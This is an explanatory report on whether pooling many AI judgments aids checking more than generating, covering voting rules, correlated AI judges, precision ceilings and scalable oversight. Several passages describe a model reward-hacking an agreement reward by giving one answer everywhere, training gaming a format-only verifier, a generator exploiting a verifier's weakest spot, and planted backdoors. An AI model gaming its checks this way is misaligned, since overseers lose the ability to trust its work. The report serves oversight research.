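# Whether pooling many AI judgments helps verification more than generation in the oversight of AI

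## The question and the terms it needs

Language models seldom answer the same question the same way twice, and developers take advantage of this by running a model many times on one task and combining the results. Suppose an overseer has a hard mathematics problem and can pay for about a hundred runs. The overseer can ask for a hundred solutions, or take a single solution and ask a hundred times whether it is correct. The question is which use of the runs helps the overseer more.

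Generating more answers and adding more judges can both have disappointing results, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures for each. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a correct solution to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. Extra judges can make the same mistakes as each other. In a related problem set, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

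Many plans for overseeing capable AI assume that checking work is easier than producing it, and that enough imperfect checks add up to a reliable one. But developers also use repetition to get better work from their models. If repetition improves the work faster than it improves the checking, more computing power leaves overseers further behind.

*Generation* here means producing a candidate, such as an answer, a proof, a program or an idea. *Verification* means judging whether a candidate is correct or good. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Filling the grid takes trial and error, while checking a full grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. The chapter also gives an example where verification is harder than generation. An attacker needs to find only one hole in a piece of software, while a checker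 has to rule out all of them.

A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Some verifiers are extremely reliable, such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Others, such as reward models and AI judges, are much less reliable. A reward model is trained to predict how good a response is, and an AI judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) treats both as functions that take a question and a response and return a number.

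### Four ways of pooling

*Pooling* means combining several outputs or verdicts into one set, score or decision. Four ways of pooling matter here. To see how much the choice of method matters, suppose that 93 of the overseer's 100 verdicts accept the solution and 7 report a serious fault.

- **Keeping every distinct candidate.** The overseer throws out duplicates and keeps the rest. This suits generation, above all when the product is a list of ideas. For problems with a right answer the usual measure is *coverage*, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. The rule leaves the job of choosing to someone else. Applied to the seven objections, it yields a list of the different faults they name.
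- **Taking a majority vote.** Each answer or verdict counts once and the most common one wins. The solution passes, 93 to 7.
- **Averaging scores.** Each verifier gives a number and the overseer takes the mean, either to compare it with a bar or to rank several candidates. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the solution scores 0.93, which clears a bar of 0.9 and misses one of 0.95.
- **Rejecting on any objection.** One report of a serious fault is enough, so the solution fails. A single false alarm would have sunk it too.

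Whether pooling helps verification depends on the pooling rule and its details. A plain average gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the success rates of their 33 verifiers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weighting the verifiers by how well they did on labelled answers beat the plain average by as much as 11.2 points. This somewhat overstates the benefit of weighting, because they set the weights using the correct answers to the test questions themselves.

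### Where producing and checking meet

*Best-of-N* uses both sides at once. The model produces N candidates, a verifier scores each of them, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Its success rate is the product of two numbers, as Iyengar writes it:

success rate = coverage × selection accuracy

Selection accuracy is the chance of submitting a correct candidate when the pool contains one. In the MATH example, the answer was selected by majority vote, and selection accuracy was about 0.44 (43 divided by 98). *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to spend computing power, recommends measuring coverage, selection accuracy and the accuracy of the returned answer separately. That seems right, since the overall success rate alone doesn't show whether coverage or selection accuracy is limiting it.

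Drawing more candidates raises coverage but may not improve selection. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small proof of this. A task has M possible actions, all sound except one, and a model proposes every action equally often, whichever one is unsound. After a million samples every action has turned up, but their frequencies don't help identify the one to avoid. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code or asking a reviewer who knows something about the task.

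Answer frequencies are often useful, though not in that example, and *self-consistency* depends on this. The method, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), is to produce many worked solutions and submit the most common final answer, whatever the working. The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more than mistaken ones do. The method needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not carry over directly to essays or full proofs.

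Self-consistency can be classed as either generation or verification. All of its cost comes from generating answers, since it uses no separate judge, but the vote also serves as a check because it decides which answer to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list majority voting among the baselines that use no verifier, whereas *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement among a model's own answers as a criterion for verifying them. The overseer's two options therefore overlap, because sampling a hundred solutions also provides a rough check on each of them.

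Training a model to maximize agreement shows how rough a proxy agreement is for correctness. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 32 attempts. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the third, accuracy on new problems rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which made its attempts agree and earned the full reward.

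### Two gaps with one name

The *generation-verification gap* is, loosely, the difference between how well a model produces correct work and how well a person or machine recognises it. Researchers measure this gap in two opposite directions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the gap as coverage minus the success rate after selection. Under this definition, a large gap means that the model produced correct answers but the verifier failed to find them. A perfect verifier would reduce the gap to zero.

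Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start from the other end. They take the average quality of a model's responses, use a verifier's scores to give better-rated responses more weight (in the simplest case by discarding everything below a threshold), and take the average again. The gap is the second average minus the first:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, which may be the same model, and J is average quality. A large gap is now desirable, because it means that filtering by the verifier improved the output. Song and colleagues also use a relative version, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement, since a model that is already right 99% of the time cannot gain more than one percentage point. Shafayat and colleagues use a similar definition, calling the gap positive when an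 answer picked from several is right more often than a single attempt.

Both gaps can be computed on the same data from an experiment in Hou's *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), using the pick-one-answer form of the second gap. Hou had a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, answer 512 grade-school word problems 32 times each, then made the verifier worse while keeping this pool of answers fixed. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, and coverage was 77.2%. The last two columns below are calculated by subtraction from Hou's success rates.

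| How the system chose among 32 answers | Success rate | Coverage minus success | Success minus single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 24.1 | 32.2 |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 31.7 | 24.6 |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 48.5 | 7.8 |
| Verifier that checks only the answer's format | 21.3% | 55.9 | 0.4 |
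| Verifier with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 56.1 | 0.2 |

The two columns always add up to 56.3, which is coverage minus the accuracy of a single attempt. It follows algebraically that, for any fixed pool, one gap grows by exactly as much as the other shrinks. If a paper reports that "the generation-verification gap was large" without defining the gap, a reader cannot tell whether the verifier was excellent or useless.

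The same holds for larger models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time, and coverage was 81.0%. Their weighted ensemble of verifiers reached 72.1%, which is 29.2 points above the first answer and 8.9 points below coverage. A plain average of ten reward models reached 41.3%, which is 1.6 points below the first answer and 39.7 points below coverage.

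From here on, *selection shortfall* means coverage minus the success rate, and *selection gain* means the success rate minus the accuracy of a single attempt. This report uses the gain to discuss whether a single model checks better than it produces, and the shortfall to discuss pooled solutions and fixed budgets, where the concern is correct work going unused. Both numbers depend on the generator as well as the verifier. If all hundred candidates are identical, for example, both are zero however good the verifier is.

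### Why oversight needs reliable checking

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI on work that people cannot judge reliably unaided. Proposals include giving human raters an AI assistant, having two models debate in front of a judge, and breaking a large task into parts small enough for a person to assess. In most of them, the judgments feed back into training, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge approves of, including work approved by mistake. CeSIA states that these techniques are viable only if verification is easier than generation. A 2023 forum post, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, more cautiously calls this an additional hope. The field is mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production.

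"Reliable" needs defining, because some errors do more harm than others. Hou also used the degraded verifiers as the reward in training. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random removed 43% of the possible gain from best-of-32 selection but had no measurable effect on training, where two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that a perfect verifier gave. Random errors average out over many training examples. Training against the verifier that looked only at format kept just 30% and 16% of the improvement, while the share of well-formatted answers rose to 97%. Hou tested one very small model with two runs per condition, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the results suggest a possible limit to the value of pooling judges for training. Averaging many verdicts is best at removing random errors, and training can already tolerate a fair number of those. The errors that ruin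 training are systematic, and a panel removes them only if its judges do not share them.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about safety research done by AI. Suppose AI agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The papers would be reassuring if their evidence were independent, but they are worth far less if all ten rest on one assumption about how such models work. Someone who still counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident, even if no paper contains an error. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, and that these protocols have no good method for recombining judgments whose uncertainties are linked.

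The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Bowkis and colleagues work, lists open questions about part of this in *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. The page concerns a model that knows more about the task than the people rating its output, who may have help from AI assistants that are also weaker than the model. AISI asks whether training signals would improve if developers pooled several people's ratings and weighted them by confidence. Developers could discount either a rater's less certain choices or raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. AISI also asks how a person could best use a potentially unlimited number of weak AI assistants, given that people may ignore such advice or follow it slavishly, and whether raters do better if they discuss a case first. The agenda belongs to a fund that opened in 2025 and, according to AISI's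 *The Alignment Project*, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

Research on brainstorming is relevant here because psychologists have measured separately how many good ideas a group produces and how well it then picks out the best ones. They have also compared people who work alone with people who hear each other's ideas. Anyone assembling a panel of AI judges must likewise decide whether the judges see each other's judgments.

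## What probability theory says about pooling candidates and pooling verdicts

An overseer can settle part of the question with arithmetic. If they know how often a model's attempts are correct, and how often the judges accept correct and wrong work, they can calculate how much one more attempt or one more verdict would help. The result depends heavily on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

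### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.2, ten attempts give coverage of 89% and twenty give 99%. Any p above zero is enough for repeated attempts to eventually produce a correct answer.

In practice coverage grows more slowly than this, because some tasks are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model in the MATH example, has an average solve rate of 27% across the problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would cover 96% of them. Iyengar gets 61% by using each problem's own solve rate. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of the extra attempts go to problems that it has already solved or is very unlikely to solve.

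Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so that its average is one half. The share of tasks left unsolved after N attempts is then 1/(N + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts. If p were one half for every task, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. One more attempt would then halve the failures, whereas with the even spread, halving them takes roughly twice as many attempts. Iyengar proves a general version, in which the failure rate falls as a power of N whose exponent depends on how many nearly impossible tasks there are. Adding a second model helps only if it does better than the first on the tasks that the first still fails.

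### Majority votes when errors are independent

The classic result on pooling verdicts is Condorcet's jury theorem, from a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. If there are two possible verdicts, one of them correct, and jurors err independently and each have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of jurors and tends to 1.

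The probability that a majority of k jurors is right is the sum of (k choose i) × c^i × (1 − c)^(k − i) over every i greater than k/2. With c = 0.7, it is 78% for three jurors and 90% for nine. If c is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single juror. With c = 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Voting, unlike coverage, therefore needs p to exceed a threshold. If all wrong attempts at each of the evenly spread tasks give the same wrong answer, a hundred attempts give coverage of 99%, but the majority answer is right for only half the tasks, those where p is above one half. When wrong attempts scatter over many answers, the threshold is lower because the correct answer only has to be the most common one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often fell below even that lower threshold on MATH, which is why its majority vote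 fell so far below its coverage.

A judge's average accuracy can hide the same problem. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and each judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Each judge is right 60% of the time, which appears to meet Condorcet's requirement of beating a coin flip. But a majority of three such judges is right 59% of the time, and a majority of nine 55%, even if the judges err independently within each type of candidate. This happens because each judge is right on only 30% of wrong candidates, and a majority is right on even fewer. For this reason, the version of the theorem that conditions on the facts of the case, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires jurors to beat a coin flip on guilty and innocent defendants separately.

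Independence also makes the margin of a vote look very informative. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right with probability 93.8% overall, but only 84.5% after an 8–6 split. Each vote of margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3. Applied to the 93–7 vote in the opening example, starting from even odds, the same rule gives odds of more than 10^31 to 1 that the solution is correct. Those odds are not believable, probably because the votes are not independent.

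### Judges that share mistakes

Running the judges in separate sessions keeps them from influencing each other but does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two and lists common causes, such as shared evidence, concepts and working conditions, that correlate votes even when voters don't communicate. AI judges read the same candidate and may have learned from much the same text.

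Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes in 1992. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the result,

P(majority right) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

where d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the panel, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. If every judge has accuracy c and every pair of judges has correlation r, then d = k(c − ½) and σ² = k × c(1 − c) × [1 + (k − 1)r]. Dividing one by the other gives

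d²/σ² = k / [1 + (k − 1)r] × (c − ½)² / [c(1 − c)]

Panel size enters only through the *effective number of votes*, k / [1 + (k − 1)r], which is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's does. This number equals k when r = 0, but for any positive r it levels off at 1/r as judges are added. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at r = 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth only about ten independent voters.

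Measured correlations are much higher than 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 was worth only about two votes.

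Ladha's bound is a guarantee, and a loose one. For nine independent judges with 70% accuracy it promises 63%, while the true figure is 90%. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a more practical conversion, which treats the vote count as roughly normal:

P(majority right) ≈ Φ( (c − ½) / √(c(1 − c)/m) )

Here m is the effective number of votes and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If judges are 70% accurate with a correlation of 0.39, a panel of nine is about 74% accurate and an unlimited panel is 76% accurate. The correlation removes most of the improvement that independent judges would give under Condorcet's theorem.

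This conversion can mislead too, because pairwise correlations do not determine how accurate a majority is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes judges who all copy one common verdict some of the time and vote independently otherwise. If they copy 39% of the time, every pair has correlation 0.39, as before. But a very large panel is right on nearly all of the other 61% of cases, so its overall accuracy approaches 88%. At the same correlation, the limit is about 75% under the beta-binomial model of *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which each case has its own chance of a correct verdict, drawn from a smooth distribution. The limit is also about 75% in the model that Li and Hai use in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), in which the judges' errors share a normally distributed factor.

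The effective number of votes is a good warning, but it only roughly predicts a panel's accuracy. *Odds Law* proves that the accuracy of a very large panel is limited by the share of cases on which each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences only add noise and never push the judges' chance of being right below one half, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. If a tenth of the cases mislead the typical judge, the panel will get that tenth wrong however many judges it has. An overseer would therefore learn more from finding those cases than from measuring the average correlation more precisely.

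### The precision ceiling

Now put the candidates and the verdicts together. Let a verifier accept a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, and it fails if the verifier accepts none. A single candidate is both correct and accepted with probability tp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that

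success rate = [tp / (tp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The first bracket is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which goes to 1 as N grows. Iyengar calls the first bracket the *precision ceiling* because success can't rise above it, no matter how many candidates there are.

If p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. Success is 38% with four candidates and 42.7% with ten, so adding more would improve it very little. Coverage at ten candidates is 89%, so the selection shortfall is about 47 points, and it grows as further candidates raise coverage.

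*Odds Law* writes the same ceiling in terms of odds, which is often easier to use:

odds after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The candidate starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the verifier multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Only a better generator (higher p) or a more discriminating verifier (higher t/f) can raise the ceiling. Pooling verdicts is an attempt to raise t/f.

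### When more verdicts help and when they hurt

Let each candidate now face k verdicts and pass if the majority accept. This replaces t and f with T and F, the rates at which a majority accepts correct and wrong work. The ceiling becomes

1 / [1 + (1 − p)/p × F/T]

which falls whenever F/T is larger than f/t. That gives Iyengar's condition. Voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

F/f > T/t

so that it inflates false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The condition does not involve p.

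If each of three independent votes accepts with probability x, the majority accepts with probability 3x² − 2x³. At t = 0.9 this gives T = 0.972, so acceptances of correct work rise by 8%. If f = 0.3, then F = 0.216, so false acceptances fall by 28% and the ceiling rises from 43% to 53%. If f = 0.7, then F = 0.784, so false acceptances rise by 12%, more than the 8% for correct work, and the ceiling drops from 24.3% to 23.7%.

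Three votes do only slight harm, but the harm grows with the size of the panel. The ceiling falls to 21.7% with nine votes and to 20% with an unlimited panel, which accepts everything and so is no better than having no panel.

With three independent votes, the inflation factor is 3x − 2x². Comparing it at f and t shows that voting hurts a verifier with f < t exactly when t + f is greater than 1.5, so voting is a risk when the judge is lenient. Three votes still help a judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.55, because the sum is only 1.45, but a very large panel of such judges would accept everything.

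Pooling correlated verdicts can do harm even when f is below one half. Iyengar gives each candidate its own chance of fooling a judge. Suppose 60% of wrong answers fool a judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% do so 5% of the time. The average false acceptance rate, f, is 47%, but a large panel accepts all of the first group. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the rest, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

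The effect on correct answers matters just as much. If the wrong answers stay the same but every correct answer has a 60% chance of being accepted in any one verdict, a large panel accepts all the correct answers. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers. A rise in false acceptances is therefore not enough reason to reject a panel, and an overseer needs verdicts on labelled examples of both correct and wrong answers.

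Even where voting raises the maximum success rate, it can be a poor use of a small number of calls. Suppose again that f = 0.3, and that each attempt and each verdict takes one call. With twelve calls, six candidates with one verdict each give a success rate of 41%, and three candidates with three verdicts each give 40%. With twenty calls, ten candidates with one verdict each give 43%, and five with three each give 48%. When calls are few, the main risk is that no candidate is correct, so it is better to add candidates. Once the success rate is close to its maximum, extra calls should go to verdicts, provided that the verdicts pass Iyengar's test.

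### Rejecting on any objection

Instead of taking a majority, the overseer can accept a candidate only if every check accepts it. If the errors are independent once the type of candidate is fixed, each check multiplies the odds by t/f. For k checks

odds after k acceptances = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)^k

The any-objection rule always raises the ceiling as long as t is greater than f, even when judges are lenient enough for voting to do harm. In that case, with f = 0.7, three checks raise the ceiling from 24% to 35% but lower the acceptance of correct work from 90% to 73%. The table uses p = 0.2 and t = 0.9 throughout.

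| Rule | Ceiling if f = 0.3 | Ceiling if f = 0.7 | Correct work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 42.9% | 24.3% | 90.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 52.9% | 23.7% | 97.2% |
| Majority of 9 | 71.7% | 21.7% | 99.9% |
| All 3 must accept | 87.1% | 34.7% | 72.9% |
| All 9 must accept | 99.98% | 70.6% | 38.7% |

False rejections matter more when there is no other candidate to turn to. A system that can draw more candidates needs extra calls after each false rejection, but an overseer with only one candidate loses a correct solution. The problem is severe with large panels, because twenty independent judges who each accept correct work 90% of the time will raise at least one objection to 88% of correct candidates.

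The rule is very efficient when checks are good and new candidates take little compute to generate. *Odds Law* considers a generator that is right 55% of the time and independent checks with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Five acceptances in a row raise reliability to 99.9%, which takes a few dozen calls, including those for discarded candidates. Voting over the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 samples to guarantee the same reliability. The example favors checking, because the generator is only slightly better than chance while each acceptance quadruples the odds that a candidate is correct. It does show, however, how many samples voting needs when accuracy is close to the 50% threshold.

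Correlated errors also weaken the rule of requiring unanimous approval. If each of k judges accepts a wrong candidate with probability f, they all accept it with probability f^k when their errors are independent. Li and Hai show that this probability is always higher when errors are shared. Iyengar's deceptive answers illustrate the size of the effect. Three independent checks with f = 0.47 would all accept a wrong answer 10% of the time, but this rises to 25% when 60% of the wrong answers each fool a judge three times in four. As the correlation approaches 1, a panel of fixed size behaves like a single judge under any voting threshold. Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign if judges tend to agree more on wrong candidates than on correct ones.

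Li and Hai build on an older analysis by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz of how organizations screen proposals. They find that the best rule requires more approvals as the harm from a false acceptance grows relative to the harm from a false rejection. An overseer guarding against a dangerous error should therefore usually want a stricter rule than a majority vote.

All of this assumes that f is fixed. For a generator that trains against the verifier, *Odds Law* replaces f with the highest rate at which the verifier accepts any kind of wrong answer the generator could supply. If that rate is as high as t, the check adds nothing, however well the verifier did on ordinary mistakes.

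### Choosing the best of many ideas

Ideas differ from answers because there may be no single right idea, and nobody can average two ideas into a better one. An overseer can average the judges' scores instead. The natural measure of success is then the quality of the chosen idea.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and measure it in standard deviations from the average idea. Each judge's score is the true quality plus normal noise. Write E for the expected best of N draws, which is 2.51 for a hundred ideas and 3.24 for a thousand. Write n for the size of one judge's noise compared with the spread in quality, and m for the effective number of judges. Averaging their scores leaves noise with variance n²/m, so the scores have variance 1 + n²/m, and the highest score lies E × √(1 + n²/m) above the mean on average. Only a share 1/(1 + n²/m) of that height reflects quality,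 and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives

expected quality of the chosen idea = E / √(1 + n²/m)

If the noise is twice the spread in quality (n = 2), one judge choosing among 100 ideas gains, on average, 1.12 standard deviations of quality over a random pick. The winning idea's score is about 5.6 of these standard deviations above average, but only a fifth of that comes from the idea's quality.

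Nine independent judges gain 2.09 on the same hundred ideas, close to the 2.51 that a perfect judge would gain. Nine judges who together are worth only two independent votes gain 1.45. In this model, one judge gains the same amount by choosing among 1,000 ideas instead of a hundred.

The comparison depends on cost. If producing an idea and scoring it once each take one call, the options look like this:

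| Ideas | Judges | Calls | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 1.12 |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 9, worth two votes | 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 200 | 4, equally correlated | 1,000 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 9, independent | 1,000 | 2.09 |

At 1,000 calls, even nine redundant judges with 100 ideas do better than one judge with five times as many. Dropping five of the nine and using their calls to generate and judge another hundred ideas does slightly better still. The remaining four judges then gain 1.51, the same as an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would gain on the original hundred. Making the judges independent would help far more than either change.

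For averaged scores with normal noise, the effective number of votes gives the exact answer, since a normal distribution depends only on its mean and variance. The other assumptions are less likely to hold. The ideas have to be independent draws, and a model that keeps repeating the same few suggestions produces fewer than N independent ideas. The judges' noise has to be unrelated to quality, and as large for excellent ideas as for ordinary ones. Extra ideas help more than the table suggests if excellent ideas are more common than a normal distribution allows, and extra judges help more than it suggests if scoring an idea takes far fewer resources than producing one.

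The judges' noise level matters most. When their noise is half the spread in quality, rather than twice the spread, one judge choosing among 500 ideas gains 2.72, while nine independent judges choosing among 100 gain 2.47. Both options use 1,000 calls. With judges that good, the overseer should use the extra calls for more ideas, even if fully independent judges were available.

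## Whether a single model checks better than it produces

The formulas for pooling start from a verifier's acceptance rates, which for an AI judge depend on how well a single model can tell good work from bad. Before researchers had many measurements, they were arguing about whether this is easier than producing good work.

### The argument that checking is easier

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) defends OpenAI's plan to have AI do much of the research on making AI safe. If evaluating research takes far less effort than doing it, people can hand the research to AI and spend their time evaluating it.

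Leike begins with an analogy from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. In Leike's everyday examples, spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the staff spend working.

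Leike's plan relies most on the example of academic research. Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they still made the same decision 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because committees can agree on a wrong decision and would often agree by chance. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

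Leike accepts that checking is not always easier than producing. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and cryptography relies on similar asymmetries. Work designed to deceive is also harder to check than honest work. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this trick will miss the backdoor.

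### Faults that nobody looks for

John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that people usually miss faults. The title refers to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects that people will be able to delegate much of AI safety work to AI. Wentworth argues that if you thoroughly researched a random object in your house, you would usually find flaws that you would have paid to avoid. You didn't notice them because you didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects research by AI to go wrong in the same way.

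The analogy with NP doesn't resolve this objection, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. Many practical questions don't have a precise test. One example from the discussion under Wentworth's post is choosing a fridge, since nobody can write down a test that only the best fridge for them would pass.

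An overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program, though. They can send back anything they don't understand and ask for something simpler. This works only when overseers know they are unsure. A commenter on the post points out that the dangerous cases are those where an overseer feels sure but has overlooked something.

Part of the disagreement is about how good the checking has to be. Another commenter replies that buyers have limited time and only need purchases that make their lives better, even if deeper research would have found something better. That seems right for fridges, but much less so for safety research, where a single missed flaw could do serious harm. Wentworth agrees that the household claim is testable but says testing it would take many expensive investigations, so for now the claim rests mostly on personal experience.

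Checking also combines two jobs, finding a fault and judging whether it is real. Wentworth's objection is mostly about finding faults. Judging a fault is often much easier once somebody has pointed it out, which is why some oversight methods train AI critics to point out faults.

### What makes a task easy to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) lists five properties of tasks that are easy to check. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passing or failing. Wei proposes that the more a task has these properties, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

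Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests can replace a slow reading of the code. But someone has to prepare the key or the tests, and a key requires that someone has already solved the problem, which isn't the case for many of the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

If Wei is right, training will improve generation fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. That leaves a verifier less room to help on those tasks, so a large gap between checking and producing may not last.

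Leike and Wei mainly compare how much effort verification and generation take. Experiments on language models mostly compare accuracy, and a quick check can still be inaccurate.

### Early measurements

Song and colleagues made one of the first broad measurements of selection gain in 2024. They used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses to every question and judged each response once. The researchers tried several ways of getting a judgment, including taking the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and asking for reasons followed by a score. They also ran knockout tournaments between pairs of responses.

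On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of these methods, even though they could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models gained when they gave reasons before their verdict. Measured as a share of the possible improvement, their gains grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model, but gains in percentage points showed no such trend.

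Models also judged each other's work. A more capable verifier increased the gain, but a more capable generator reduced it, because its remaining mistakes were harder to spot. When a smaller model judged a larger one, there was sometimes no gain. This is discouraging for oversight, where the overseer is often the weaker party.

Song and colleagues also found that Qwen-2 7B gained nothing from judging its own answers to easy four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, although Sudoku should be ideal for checking. It solved 2.1% of them. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers by its own judgments raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. The smaller models may have lacked the skill that even a simple check requires. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model gained less than one point. The researchers explain that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so looking at its answer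 again adds nothing.

The different ways of asking often disagreed about which responses were good. For Qwen-2 72B, keeping only responses that passed three different checks gave a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. So one model can supply several partly independent checks, although the benefit here was small.

An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox*, found evidence to the contrary. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language and image models and concluded that, unlike people, they can produce impressive work without understanding it equally well. The strength of the effect varied with the task. Because the comparison is with people, the result doesn't mean that the models always judged less accurately than they produced, but it does suggest that a model that writes like an expert may not be able to review work as well as an expert can.

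These models are all old, so their results are best treated as historical. Later work, however, has examined the trivia result more closely with current models.

### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate the ability to state a fact from the ability to recognise it. They invented 150 facts that no model could have encountered before, such as that the medicine Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten sentences about each fact. During training they asked each model to supply the answer, to judge the correct answer and to judge a wrong one. Checking accuracy is the average accuracy on the two judging tasks, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%.

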